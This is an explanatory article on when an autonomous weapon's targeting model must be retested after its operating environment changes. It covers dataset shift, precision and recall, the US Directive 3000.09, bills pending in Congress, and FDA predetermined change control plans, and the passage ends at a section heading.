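# When a new operating environment requires a weapon's targeting model to be tested again

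## What is tested, and why the result belongs to the conditions tested

A targeting model is trained software that detects, classifies or selects objects as targets from sensor data. Armed forces build such models into drones, missiles and systems that sort surveillance imagery, and they test them before use. Each test uses one camera and the vehicles available, over a certain kind of ground in a certain season. When armed forces take the weapon to war in a different place, someone has to decide whether the earlier results still apply or the weapon needs testing again.

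### From images to a tested weapon

The input is usually a video frame, a grid of numbers recording brightness or, with an infrared camera, heat. For each object it detects, the model outputs a box around the object, a label such as "armoured vehicle" and a score, commonly between 0 and 1. Designers set a threshold for that score. If an object scores above it, the weapon treats the object as a target or offers it to an operator as a candidate. Lowering the threshold catches more real targets but also causes the model to mistake more other objects, such as tractors, for targets. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) states that, for classifiers in general, a change that makes a model recognise more of a class will generally also raise its false alarms for that class.

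A targeting model learns to recognize tanks from examples rather than written rules. Developers collect many images, people correctly label the vehicles in them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels as often as possible. A computer vision model may have hundreds of millions of these numbers, and they have no plain meaning. If every tank in the training images stood on a green field, an engineer could not tell from the numbers whether the model identifies tanks by the turret or by the field.

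Testing therefore means giving the model images that played no part in its training. The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), a manual for AI-enabled and autonomous systems, divides the data into four sets. Developers train the model on a training set and tune its settings on a validation set from the same population. Developers and testers share a test set for the finished model. Only testers hold an independent test set, which shares no images with the others and must include examples unlike the training data. That last requirement matters because developers commonly make a test set by putting aside 10 to 30 per cent of the images they already have. If all of those images came from the same summer flights, the test set has the same light, crops and camera as the training set. A high score on it is evidence that the model can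 handle new images of a familiar kind, but it is no evidence of how the model will perform in snow.

Validation in the wider sense means testing whether a system does what its users need under the conditions in which they will use it, while verification checks that the system matches its specification. The term "validation set" can mislead newcomers, because developers use that set for tuning. The Department of Defense guidebook adds accreditation, the official acceptance of a model or dataset for a specific purpose, and lists questions for anyone who wants to use it beyond that purpose. These include whether performance declines gradually at the boundaries or can fail suddenly, and what further testing a new mission would need. When the guidebook came out in February 2025, the Pentagon had published no procedures or standards specifically for validating and accrediting machine-learning models.

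The operating environment is the terrain, season, weather, people, objects and adversary behaviour amid which a force uses a weapon. The operating envelope is the stated range of conditions within which someone has approved the weapon for use. When the environment changes, the envelope stays the same unless someone revises it. A vaguely worded envelope can also include conditions that nobody tested. For example, "day and night, all weather" includes flight over snow-covered ground, even if no tester ever flew the weapon there.

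The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that governs such weapons in the United States, defines fielding as making a weapon available for operational use rather than for tests, exercises or experiments. The directive also calls for monitoring after fielding to catch changes in the weapon or its environment that require more testing. It is unclear how reliably programmes do this. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a survey of officials working on ten Pentagon AI projects, some of which identify targets automatically. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), six of the ten officials had identified risks in operational use, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring their projects after deployment.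 The sample is small, and some of the projects were at an early stage.

### An invented case

In this hypothetical example, an army has a loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area and then dives on a target. Its targeting model recognises armoured vehicles. Once launched, the drone selects and attacks targets without further action by an operator, which makes it an autonomous weapon system under the directive's definition. The army validated it over temperate farmland in summer, and it did well.

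The army now sends the weapon to a snow-covered theatre where many civilian lorries use the roads. The munitions arrive with a replacement camera, and the enemy has set out decoys built to look like armoured vehicles. The targeting model has exactly the same parameters as when it passed its tests.

### Images, mix and meaning

Engineers would say that the munition faces distribution shift, a difference between the data developers used to train or test a model and the data the model receives in use. The more common term in research papers is "dataset shift". *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) traces that term to J. Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues and lists four other names for it, so readers have to check each author's definitions.

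The mathematics is short. Let X be the image of an object and Y its true class, say armoured vehicle or lorry. The pair has a joint probability distribution, which can be split in two ways:

P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y | X) = P(Y) · P(X | Y)

Here P(X) is how often each kind of picture occurs, and P(Y | X) is the chance that a picture of that kind shows a given class. P(Y) is the mix of classes on the ground, and P(X | Y) is how each class looks to the sensor. *Shift Happens* (2021) defines dataset shift as any change in the joint distribution, but in practice it matters which part has changed.

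Snow and the new camera change the images. The textbook name is covariate shift, and *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022) defines it as a change in P(X) while P(Y | X) stays the same. A picture of a tank under snow is still a picture of a tank, and a person labelling it would give the right answer. The model may fail all the same, because nothing in training ever forced it to get such pictures right. (A replacement camera might also blur away the detail that separates a tank from a tractor. In that case P(Y | X) has moved as well and the tidy definition no longer fits.)

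The lorries change how often each class of vehicle appears, P(Y), but not what each class looks like. This is called prior probability shift, or label shift. The model mistakes the same small share of lorries for armour as it did in summer, but there are now far more lorries, so more of the objects it flags are civilian. This is the easiest shift to correct if somebody knows the new mix. *Shift Happens* describes an adjustment by Bayes' theorem, which multiplies the model's old probability for each class by the ratio of that class's new frequency to its old one, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. An army will have difficulty learning the new mix, because a reliable count of lorries and armoured vehicles in enemy territory is the kind of information it sent the drone to collect.

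The meaning of a cue can change too. Suppose only farmers used to drive a certain type of truck, but the enemy has now requisitioned it to carry rocket launchers. The truck looks the same, but its correct classification has changed. This is concept shift, a change in the relation between image and class. Decoys cause it in the opposite direction, by making a tank's outline weaker evidence of a tank. *Shift Happens* describes concept shift as hard to adapt to in general, because the relation has changed in an unknown way. Running the old test again won't reveal the problem, because its labels still record the truck as civilian and the model will pass with the same good score as before.

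Real deployments mix these kinds of shift, and their definitions can overlap. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) points out that the same change can count as both covariate shift and prior probability shift unless an author defines the terms to exclude each other. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) concludes that, under its assumptions, the data alone are not enough to distinguish the two. For example, if the munitions report twice as many armoured vehicles in the first week of snow, there may be more armoured vehicles in the area, or the model may be misclassifying snow-covered lorries as armoured vehicles. The images are unlabelled, so somebody has to find out what was actually on the road.

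### What an overall accuracy figure leaves out

Accuracy is the share of outputs that are correct. The figures below are invented. They are for a test of 1,000 vehicle images, sorted by the conditions in which the camera took them.

| Condition | Images | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer, clear | 900 | 882 | 98% |
| Summer, rain or dusk | 80 | 72 | 90% |
| Snow | 20 | 8 | 40% |
| All conditions | 1,000 | 962 | 96.2% |

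An official who reads only the bottom row approves a model that is right 96 times in 100 overall but wrong more often than right in snow. Snow makes up only 2 per cent of the images, so the result in snow hardly affects the total. The overall figure would be 95.4 per cent if the model got every snow image wrong and 97.4 per cent if it got every one right. Twenty snow images are also too few to settle how bad the problem is. With 8 correct out of 20, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20 to 64 per cent.

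*Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* uses the term "local covariate shift" for the corresponding problem in use, where a change affects only certain parts of the population. For example, if some vehicles have fresh white paint, the model may fail on those while its average performance over all vehicles barely changes.

Sorting results by condition helps, and so does a better choice of measure. The Department of Defense guidebook gives the example of a model that always predicts "no terrorist attack": it is almost perfectly accurate and entirely useless. Testers therefore also report precision, the share of objects flagged as targets that really are targets, and recall, the share of real targets that the model flags. With true positives TP, false positives FP and false negatives FN:

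precision = TP / (TP + FP)  recall = TP / (TP + FN)

A munition with low precision often attacks lorries, and one with low recall misses many tanks. Precision depends on the mix of objects present as well as on the model. Adding lorries lowers it even if the model handles each lorry exactly as before, so a precision figure measured on summer farmland applies only there. Technical measures of a model or system may also not correlate directly with operational performance, according to CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank.

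### Tests, legal reviews and approvals

People use "revalidation" to mean renewed validation, legal review, or official approval. Strictly, it means only the first, which is engineering work done after a system or its conditions of use have changed. For example, testers fly the munition over snow and count its errors. In a legal review, a state examines whether a weapon, or a modification of one, can be used lawfully. In an official approval, someone with authority decides that the weapon may enter development or service. In the United States, the most important approval is the senior review, in which high-ranking Pentagon officials must agree before certain autonomous weapons enter formal development and again before fielding.

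The Department of Defense directive ties testing, legal review and senior review to different events. A change in the design or the operational environment may lead to more testing. Legal review accompanies the acquisition, procurement or modification of a weapon. Senior review depends on whether the weapon still falls within what the officials approved.

A change may require retesting, legal review or renewed approval without requiring the others. Snow is a clear reason to test, but it alters nothing on the munition, so it is hard to see it as a "modification" that requires another legal review under the directive's wording. The replacement camera is a modification, so it requires both testing and legal review, though the reviewers may find that it raises no new question of law. A state that joins a treaty restricting a type of warhead has a legal question to answer, even though its targeting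 model recognises vehicles exactly as before. An approval with an end date lapses on that date, even if neither the weapon nor the battlefield has changed.

The Pentagon's 2026 memo on counter-drone weapons sets separate rules for legal and safety reviews, as described in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. Legal reviews should generally take no more than 10 days once the reviewers have the information they need. The services may not repeat a weapons safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk.

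A commander who hears that the munition "has been revalidated" may not know whether a lawyer has given an opinion, an official in Washington has signed an approval, or testers have measured its error rates in snow. Only the error rates bear on whether it will dive on a lorry, but the legal opinion and the approval also depend on them. The directive is meant to reduce unintended engagements, meaning force used against people or objects that commanders and operators did not mean to attack, to an acceptable level. It lists decoys and unanticipated battlefield situations among the causes of "failure". A lawyer or official who has only the summer results cannot judge whether the risk of such engagements is acceptable in the new theatre.

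There are five competing views on what should happen to a weapon like the munition. The United States directive requires senior officials to judge whether the new conditions differ substantially from those they approved. Medical-device regulators let a manufacturer agree with them in advance on changes it may make without a new application. Aviation authorities approve an aircraft or system within stated limits and expect operators to stay inside them. Advocates of speed argue that delay also causes deaths, and the counter-drone memo tells officials to treat delay as an operational risk. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) describes the memo as a reform of lengthy approval processes. Advocates of legal limits distrust official discretion, and Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal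 and security risks of autonomous weapons. The five views differ partly on the facts of which changes of environment degrade target recognition and by how much, and partly on how large a change should make new tests compulsory. They also differ on whether anyone can hold an army at war to limits on use that it accepted beforehand.

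## The United States directive: officials judge whether the difference is substantial

Directive 3000.09 has a fixed list of the kinds of change that can send an approved weapon back to senior officials, but it leaves people to decide whether a particular change is large enough. The Pentagon issued the first version in November 2012 and replaced it in January 2023. The directive is internal policy that binds the military services, the defence agencies and the combatant commands (the headquarters that run American operations). The Pentagon can rewrite it without a vote in Congress.

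The rationale is that nobody can specify in advance how much snow, or how many decoys, should send a weapon back for review, so people who know the weapon and the theatre have to judge. How well that works depends a good deal on the directive's wording, which sets what officials must compare and when.

### The five factors

Autonomous weapons outside a few exempt categories need two approvals. Under the Department of Defense directive, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve a weapon before formal development. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment takes the place of the research under secretary. Paragraph 1.2.c(2) sends a modified version of an approved weapon through both stages again if it differs substantially from the original in any of five respects.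 Paragraph 4.1.a repeats the rule for a "variant". The five factors are these (the examples are illustrations and do not come from the directive):

- the system's algorithms, for example a targeting model that developers have retrained on new images
- the missions the weapon is intended for, for example guarding a bridge when officials approved it for attacking convoys
- the operational environments it is intended for, for example snow-covered ground in place of farmland
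- the targets it is intended for, for example radar vehicles as well as tanks
- the countermeasures that planners expect from the enemy, for example decoys or jamming.

The difference must be substantial, and the weapon must also fall "outside the scope of what was previously approved" in the senior review. Officials therefore compare the new version with the old one and with what the earlier approval covered.

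A clear merit of this benchmark is that it compares the weapon with the version the senior officials reviewed. If developers retrain the munition's model every month, after two years it may behave quite differently from the one that passed, even if no single update changes much. On the natural reading of the clause, all of those changes count together, so a service cannot clear the latest version by comparing it with last month's.

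### What the wording leaves open

The directive's glossary defines "operator" and "fielding" but not "operational environment". The term surely covers terrain and weather, but an official could reasonably read it as either including or excluding civilian traffic. The choice matters for a targeting model because a theatre full of lorries can make a precise weapon imprecise even if the landscape hasn't changed.

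The directive sets no threshold for "substantially." It gives no error rate, no minimum number of tested conditions and no example of a difference that was or wasn't substantial.

The reference to the earlier approval causes more trouble than either of these. Two approvals for the same munition could rest on the same summer tests. One might cover attacks on armoured vehicles over temperate farmland between April and October, while the other covers such attacks in land operations. Only the second would include use in snow, so the army would have to return to the senior officials only if those officials had carefully limited the original approval. A programme office that would rather not return has a reason to ask for the broader wording.

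The directive does give officials grounds for narrower approvals, because it incorporates the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI. One of these calls for "explicit, well-defined uses" and for testing within those uses throughout a system's life. Officials who applied it strictly would refuse to approve a system for land operations in general if it had been tested only on summer flights. But the review criteria do not require them to list the terrain, seasons or sensors that the tests covered, so officials must also judge how broad an approval should be.

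It is also unclear whether the clause applies when an army moves a weapon without altering it. Both paragraphs concern a "modified version" or "variant" of an approved weapon. On a narrow reading, a munition with the same hardware and software is neither, so flying it over snow does not trigger the clause. On a wider reading, a change in the intended environment is enough to make a new version, because the list includes environments and enemy countermeasures, which are not parts of the machine. The wider reading makes better sense of the list, but the directive's flow chart fits the narrow one better, since it begins when someone proposes a system for formal development or fielding, and a weapon already in service has passed that point.

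The clause is also limited by timing, because it refers to *intended* environments and *expected* countermeasures, which depend on plans. If winter comes early, or the enemy builds a decoy that nobody foresaw, the plans stay the same until somebody notices and revises them.

A military service usually makes the first judgment about whether its modified weapon needs senior approval, because the services submit weapons for that approval. The service may consult the Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group, which brings together policy, acquisition, research, legal, testing and AI officials with members of the Joint Staff. The group advises on this question when a service or agency asks. The directive does not explicitly task the group with looking for weapons that a service has decided not to submit.

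### Duties that continue after fielding

Besides the senior review, the directive sets out separate duties in Section 3 to test and monitor a weapon. These duties apply whether or not changes to the weapon are large enough to require a new approval.

Paragraph 3.c requires any change to the weapon after initial operational testing to go through appropriate validation and testing, to make sure that critical safety features have not degraded. Testers are to use automated tools, including simulation, whenever feasible, and to look for new operating states. An operating state describes what the system is doing at a given moment. For the munition, the states might be searching, tracking and diving, and a table called the state transition matrix records how the system can move from one to another. A new state needs its own tests, as the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation directs.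 A change to the matrix may require a new operational test of the whole weapon.

This scheme suits conventional software better than a targeting model. Retraining can change which vehicles the munition tracks without changing the states or the matrix. The general duty to test changes still applies, but the provision for a full operational retest may never apply. The drafters clearly expected frequent updates, because Paragraph 3.b requires tests to confirm that developers can rapidly reprogram a weapon's algorithms on new data. Each reprogramming changes the algorithms, so somebody must decide whether the change is substantial.

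Paragraph 3.d requires the service that owns the weapon to provide for monitoring to identify when a change in the design or the operational environment calls for more testing. The purpose is "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will continue to avoid unintended engagements and resist interference. Paragraph 4.1.d(2) requires the senior officials to verify, before fielding, that a regime exists to monitor changes in the environment, "data inputs" and use. "Data inputs" is the directive's closest term for distribution shift, and it would cover a new camera or white paint on the enemy's vehicles.

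Neither paragraph specifies what to measure or how often, so much depends on the standards that the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation sets for collecting data after fielding. Collecting the data is also difficult. A loitering munition destroys itself when it attacks, leaving little to check unless it has transmitted its images first. Even with the images, somebody must find out what the vehicle it attacked really was.

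Paragraph 2.12 bears most directly on the moment of use. Combatant commanders must use these weapons in a manner consistent with their design, testing, certification and approval, and with the associated training and doctrine. A commander fighting in snow who knows that testers flew the munition only over summer farmland has good reason not to use it, even if the approval is broad and the army has not changed the weapon. This comes close to a duty to stay within the tested conditions, but the paragraph does not specify how closely conditions must match those of the tests or give the commander a procedure for ordering new ones. It also depends on the commander receiving an accurate account of the test conditions. The obvious place for that account is the training and doctrine that the directive requires to explain a system's limitations.

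### Weapons that escape the senior review

Under the Department of Defense directive, a weapon is semi-autonomous if it is meant to engage only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. Such weapons do not need the senior review. They may still use software to find, identify and rank potential targets, as long as the operator decides which to engage. A particular formation of tanks counts as a specific group, but a particular model of tank does not, so an operator who releases a munition to attack any tank of one model in the area is using an autonomous weapon.

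The invented munition would therefore no longer be subject to the senior review if the army added a radio link and an operator who had to confirm each target, even though the targeting model and the snow would be the same. An operator who can see the picture may well notice that the model has labelled a lorry as armour. But the operator sees the same poor image that caused the model's error, usually has little time, and sees only what the model presents. The five factors offer no protection here. The duties to test changes and to monitor the environment still apply, because Section 3 covers semi-autonomous weapons too.

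Other exemptions cover some autonomous weapons that operators supervise. One covers weapons used against equipment, not people, in the local defence of bases and crewed platforms from sudden or massed attacks. The 2023 text added a similar exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles and vessels. Commanders need specific approval to use an exempt weapon outside its exemption, for example to hunt trucks with a gun exempted for shooting down incoming drones at a base.

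It is unclear how many weapons the five factors currently apply to. In June 2026 a Pentagon official stated that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. If that is accurate, operators select the targets wherever AI targeting models are now in service, so the testing and monitoring duties would apply to those models but the renewed senior review would not.

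The directive may not cover some targeting software, since it excludes unarmed platforms and systems that are not weapon systems. Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of the Washington think tank CSIS argue in *Defining Autonomy* that officials still think of an autonomous weapon as the drone or munition that delivers the force. They would extend the definition to software that selects targets and directs other weapons. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) also wants the definitions updated, though not replaced. Whether the directive covers such software matters for retesting because a model in a command post that chooses targets for a hundred drones can encounter snow just as a model inside one munition can, and its errors would affect more weapons.

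### What was new in 2023

The Department of Defense's 2012 version of the directive already required a senior review before development and another before fielding, but it did not say when a change to an approved weapon required a new one. It required retests after "any further changes to the system", so no retest rule covered an unaltered weapon sent to a new theatre. It mentioned the environment mainly as something to reproduce in the first round of tests. The five factors and the duty to monitor the operational environment were added later.

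The 2012 version of the directive already required commanders, in almost the same words, to keep a weapon's use consistent with its testing and approval. It also called for a regression test after software changes, meaning a rerun of earlier tests to see whether an update has broken anything that used to work.

Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office responsible, told Breaking Defense (2023) that the revision was "not a major policy change" and that one aim was to clarify the language. That may be a fair description of the policy as a whole, but it understates the change to retesting, because the directive did not instruct the services to watch for a new environment before 2023.

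The revision also changed the waiver. Under Paragraph 4.2 of the 2023 text, any one of the senior reviewing officials may ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". The clause doesn't define urgent need, set an end date for the waiver, or require the missed review to be carried out later.

The waiver covers only Section 4 and Paragraph 1.2.c, which contain the senior approvals and the checks that go with them. It does not cover Section 3, so the service must still carry out the tests and monitoring, but nobody outside the service has to verify before fielding that they exist. The 2012 waiver expressly preserved the legal review. The 2023 clause does not, but the services' separate duty to carry out legal reviews lies outside the part that the Deputy Secretary can waive.

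### The munition under the directive

The hypothetical munition fits none of the exemptions, so it would have gone through the senior review before the army fielded it. The table shows how the directive applies to the four changes that come with its new theatre.

| Change | Is it one of the five factors? | Do the directive's duties lead to new tests? |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | Yes, operational environment | Yes, if monitoring shows a need |
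| Civilian lorries | Only if "environment" includes traffic | Yes, if monitoring shows a need |
| Replacement camera | No | Yes, as a change to the system |
| Decoys | Yes, if planners expect them | Yes, if monitoring shows a need |

The camera row is odd because the list of factors omits sensors, although a new sensor alters every image the model receives. Retraining the model to suit the camera counts as a change in algorithms, but installing the camera without retraining doesn't count, even though it is riskier.

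Yet the new camera may send the munition back to the senior officials. Fitting it makes the weapon a modified version on any reading, so the army must consider whether the environments and countermeasures that version is intended to face are substantially different, as they are here because of the snow and decoys. If the army had kept the old camera, it could have argued that there was no modified version and that Paragraph 1.2.c(2) did not apply, even though the snow would have posed much the same danger.

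If the earlier approval covered temperate farmland in summer, the natural conclusion is that the new theatre falls outside it and the munition needs both approvals again. If the approval covered land operations generally, the army's staff could conclude that the munition is still within scope and submit nothing. The army would still have to test the camera and provide for monitoring, and the commander would still have to use the munition in ways consistent with the tests. A conscientious army would fly the munition over snow in either case, but a hurried one could test the camera in good light, find no loss of critical safety features, and deploy it.

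### For and against judgment

The best argument for leaving the decision to officials is that a numerical threshold is hard to choose. Suppose the munition's model flags 90 per cent of armoured vehicles and wrongly flags 5 per cent of lorries, and that snow changes neither rate. In the summer theatre, it encounters 100 armoured vehicles and 100 lorries. It flags 90 of the armoured vehicles and 5 of the lorries, so it classifies 92.5 per cent of all vehicles correctly. In the winter theatre, it encounters 100 armoured vehicles and 900 lorries. It flags 90 armoured vehicles and 45 lorries, so a third of the vehicles the munition would attack are lorries. Yet the model's accuracy rises to 94.5 per cent, because most of the vehicles are lorries and it usually classifies lorries correctly.

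A rule requiring new tests whenever accuracy fell below 90 per cent would not be triggered in this case. The rule could use precision instead, but the army probably does not have the count of enemy vehicles needed to calculate it. A rule based on how different the images look might require new tests after a harmless change in the colour of the fields, but not after the enemy put a truck to a new use. An experienced tester who knows the roads are full of lorries would see the problem without any of these rules.

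The conditions that matter also differ from one weapon to another. Breaking Defense quoted the analyst Kallenborn, who called the policy issues complex, "highly technical, and often very context dependent". He compared an undersea drone that hunts submarines, a very large swarm and a robot dog with a gun. Snow may stop the robot dog from working but is irrelevant to the undersea drone. The same error rate would also be more dangerous in a town than in an empty sea. The directive allows for these differences by tying the standard of testing to the potential consequences of an unintended engagement, which a single threshold for all weapons could not do.

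The objection is that outsiders cannot tell whether officials exercised the judgment well, or at all. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that nine months after the 2023 revision, Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had gone through the review or when. The military has good reasons to keep the details of a weapon secret, but a vague legal standard usually becomes clearer through published decisions that people can compare. Without them, the meaning of "substantially" depends on how the last group of officials interpreted it, and the next service to modify a weapon may not know that interpretation.

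A vague standard can make some offices too cautious and others not cautious enough. Under the 2012 text, the scope and purpose of the review were unclear, and according to Lawfare some Pentagon leaders treated it as a bureaucratic barrier to developing autonomous systems at all. Both supporters and critics of autonomous weapons therefore have reason to want clearer wording.

The argument for relying on officials' judgment works against a rule based on a single accuracy figure. It is weaker against a rule that would require a modest test in each new condition on a written list and let officials interpret the results, because that rule needs no agreed measure of how different two environments are. The directive has the research under secretary oversee work on "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" for autonomy in weapons, so its drafters saw some use for numbers, but they did not connect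 those thresholds to the clause on renewed review.

### The rewrite ordered in 2026

President Trump ordered an update to the directive on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the defense secretary) 90 days, until 3 September, to issue it. The Pentagon must then review the directive every year, which CSIS describes as the policy's first fixed revision cycle.

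The memorandum contains no rule on when to retest a weapon, and its general policy could support a stronger or a weaker trigger. It directs agencies, under the heading of adoption, to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". Under assurance, it calls for rigorous measures, including testing, evaluation, validation and verification. A renewed senior review could be treated as such a barrier or as one of those measures.

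The memorandum's definitions are more useful. It defines reliability as performing as required under given conditions, and robustness as maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". The summer tests in the invented case are evidence of reliability over farmland, but of very little else. If the new directive required evidence of robustness in this sense, testers would have to fly weapons outside their approved conditions before any deployment raised the question of retesting. The memorandum also called for standardised methods for testing AI in national security systems within 120 days, to be published "where appropriate".

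A week after the order, US Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the risks of a rapid update. He asked how the Pentagon would reduce them if the revision sped up fielding, shortened testing and validation, or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment over the use of force.

No revised directive had become public by early December 2026, three months after the deadline, though one may exist. The Pentagon revised its doctrine on choosing targets in April without announcing it, and the change became known in June through the Bloomberg report that NDTV carried. The January 2023 text is the latest public version of the directive.

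### Proposals in Congress

Several senators have tried to put parts of the directive into law, which would make those parts harder for the Pentagon to rewrite. The U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), written by Senators Coons and Reed, would require the research under secretary to verify a weapon before prototyping or formal development and again before fielding, consulting the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs the second time. It would also make each verification expire after three years, so the weapon would then need a new one even if neither it nor its surroundings had changed.

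An outsider can check an expiry date more easily than whether conditions "substantially differ", but the date has little to do with changes such as snow. A munition verified in June could face its first winter six months later, with two and a half years left before its verification expires. For changes of environment, the bill relies on monitoring duties that closely follow the directive's. It has no list of five factors, and it treats a "substantially similar variant" of a verified weapon as verified too. The bill doesn't define that phrase either, so officials would still have to judge how much difference matters, perhaps with a presumption in favour of approval.

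The Coons-Reed bill's waiver is narrower than the directive's. It covers only the updated legal review before fielding, in response to a real conflict or a compelling national interest. Oddly, the under secretary could "temporarily" waive the review "for longer than one year", with no upper limit. A separate exception, which may matter more, would let the Secretary of Defense exempt a weapon that no operator continuously monitors, if he reviews it and finds it safer and more reliable for its intended use than verified alternatives under continuous human supervision. He would have to notify the congressional defence committees, and any one of them could object within 30 days. As worded, the exemption would remove the three-year limit and the bill's testing and monitoring duties, so one favourable review could exempt the invented munition from the whole scheme. The published copy has no bill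 number and names no committee.

Senator Schiff introduced the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* on 8 June 2026, and the U.S. Senate referred it to the Armed Services Committee. With some exceptions, the bill would extend the senior review to semi-autonomous weapons that use AI to generate, prioritise or recommend targets. The munition would then no longer escape review when the army adds an operator. The bill would also require continuous monitoring for changes in design or environment that call for more testing or legal review. Under the 2023 directive, a change of environment alone does not clearly lead to a legal review.

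Schiff's bill would also require designers to build each weapon so that, during operations, a designated commander must review any material expansion of its target set or geographic scope before it happens. Moving the munition to a new theatre seems to count as such an expansion, but the arrival of winter in the old theatre does not, because it changes the images without changing the geographic scope. Someone would also have to interpret "materially", much as someone must now interpret "substantially". The same is true of the "material change" that permits a second safety review under the September 2026 counter-drone memo.

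The annual defence authorisation act is another possible route. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported in July that a Senate panel had approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons. Section 917 of the Senate Armed Services Committee's bill for fiscal year 2027 would authorise a command for robotic and autonomous systems with its own budget and authority over operational tests, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. Such a command might test weapons in new conditions faster than the present system does, but it would also have a strong interest in finding that they work. In October 2026, only the Senate version contained the provision, and Congress had not settled the final act.

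## Medical devices: changes approved in advance

Under Directive 3000.09, officials decide whether a change matters after someone has proposed it. American medical-device regulation allows them to decide earlier. A manufacturer can list the changes it expects to make, describe how it will test each one, and agree on the pass marks with the regulator before it sells the first device. An army that followed this practice would plan for winter, a replacement camera and likely decoys while it was still developing the munition.

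### The ordinary rule for a changed device

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its purpose is to diagnose or treat disease. Many devices reach the market through a premarket notification, or 510(k), in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to a "predicate", a device already lawfully on sale. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, which requires more evidence.

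21 CFR 807.81(a)(3), reproduced by FindLaw, requires a manufacturer to submit a new notification before it significantly changes a 510(k) device's design, components, method of manufacture or intended use. A change is significant if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or if it is a major change in the intended use. The rule for devices with premarket approval is stricter because it covers changes that affect safety or effectiveness even if the effect is not significant.

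The FDA's criterion is the effect a change could have, whereas the Pentagon's directive uses how much a new version of a weapon differs from the old one. The FDA's criterion suits a trained model better, because a small change to the input can greatly reduce performance. But the FDA sets no numerical threshold for "significantly" either, and the manufacturer makes the first judgment, much as a military service does under the directive.

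The rule is awkward for AI software. Retraining can affect safety, so a manufacturer that retrains its model every few months might have to apply for approval each time. It could avoid applying by leaving an older, worse model in use.

In December 2022, Congress added section 515C to the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Under that section, as printed in the U.S. Code, a manufacturer needs no new submission for a change that is consistent with a predetermined change control plan, which the FDA approves along with the device. According to an FDA presentation, the section covers every type of device, not only software.

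Under the section, the FDA may approve a plan only if the device "remains safe and effective without any change". A manufacturer therefore can't get approval for a poor device by promising to improve it. Under a similar rule for weapons, an army could not field a munition for winter use by promising to retrain its targeting model once snow fell.

### What a plan contains

The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) gives detailed advice for AI-enabled devices. The agency first proposed such plans in a 2019 discussion paper and published draft guidance in 2023. The current edition, issued in August 2025 under the same title, keeps the same three parts, according to a summary by the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025). The guidance is not binding, so a manufacturer may propose another approach that satisfies the law.

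The first part, the description of modifications, lists each planned change and the reason for it. The FDA wants a limited number of specific changes that testers can check. The manufacturer also states how often it expects to update the device, whether software or people will make the update, and whether every device will receive it or only those at certain hospitals. Suitable changes include retraining on new data of the same type, accepting images from another make of scanner, and improving performance for a subgroup of the patients the device already serves.

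The second part, the modification protocol, covers four subjects:

- **Data.** The manufacturer explains how it will collect new cases and establish the correct answer for each. Developers must not see the test cases, which should generally come from several sites that supplied no training data.
- **Retraining.** It names the parts of the model that may change and the events that will start retraining, such as a certain quantity of new data or an observed drift in the data.
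- **Performance.** It fixes the measures, the statistical tests and the pass marks. If a modified model fails, the manufacturer records the failure and does not release the change. It may test again only if it finds that the cause had nothing to do with the plan.
- **Updates.** It explains how it will install the new version, revise the label, tell users and monitor results. The FDA also asks whether there are criteria for returning devices to an earlier version.

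Testers must compare each new version with both the original device and the latest version, so small updates count cumulatively, as they seem to under the directive. Similarly, when a manufacturer uses a device with a plan as the predicate for a new product, Section 515C requires it to use the version that the FDA cleared before any changes under the plan.

The third part is the impact assessment, in which the manufacturer sets out the benefits and risks of each change, how the changes affect one another, and the combined effect of making them all. For example, a model retrained for a new scanner might perform worse on images from the old one.

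In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples of the scheme, a manufacturer has software that analyses photographs of skin lesions and has validated it with a single camera. Its plan allows other phones and tablets if their cameras meet a minimum specification and the software performs as well with them in a set test. The manufacturer adds two smartphones that qualify and needs no new submission. It then wants to use a thermographic camera, which records heat, but has to apply again because the plan does not include that technology.

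In another example, the plan for software that recommends ventilator settings allowed retraining for patients with a particular condition. The manufacturer retrained the model as planned but had to use a different reference standard, which is the method of deciding what the right answer was. The FDA would require a new submission even though the plan listed the change, because approval covers the method of testing as well as the change.

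### Changes that a plan cannot cover

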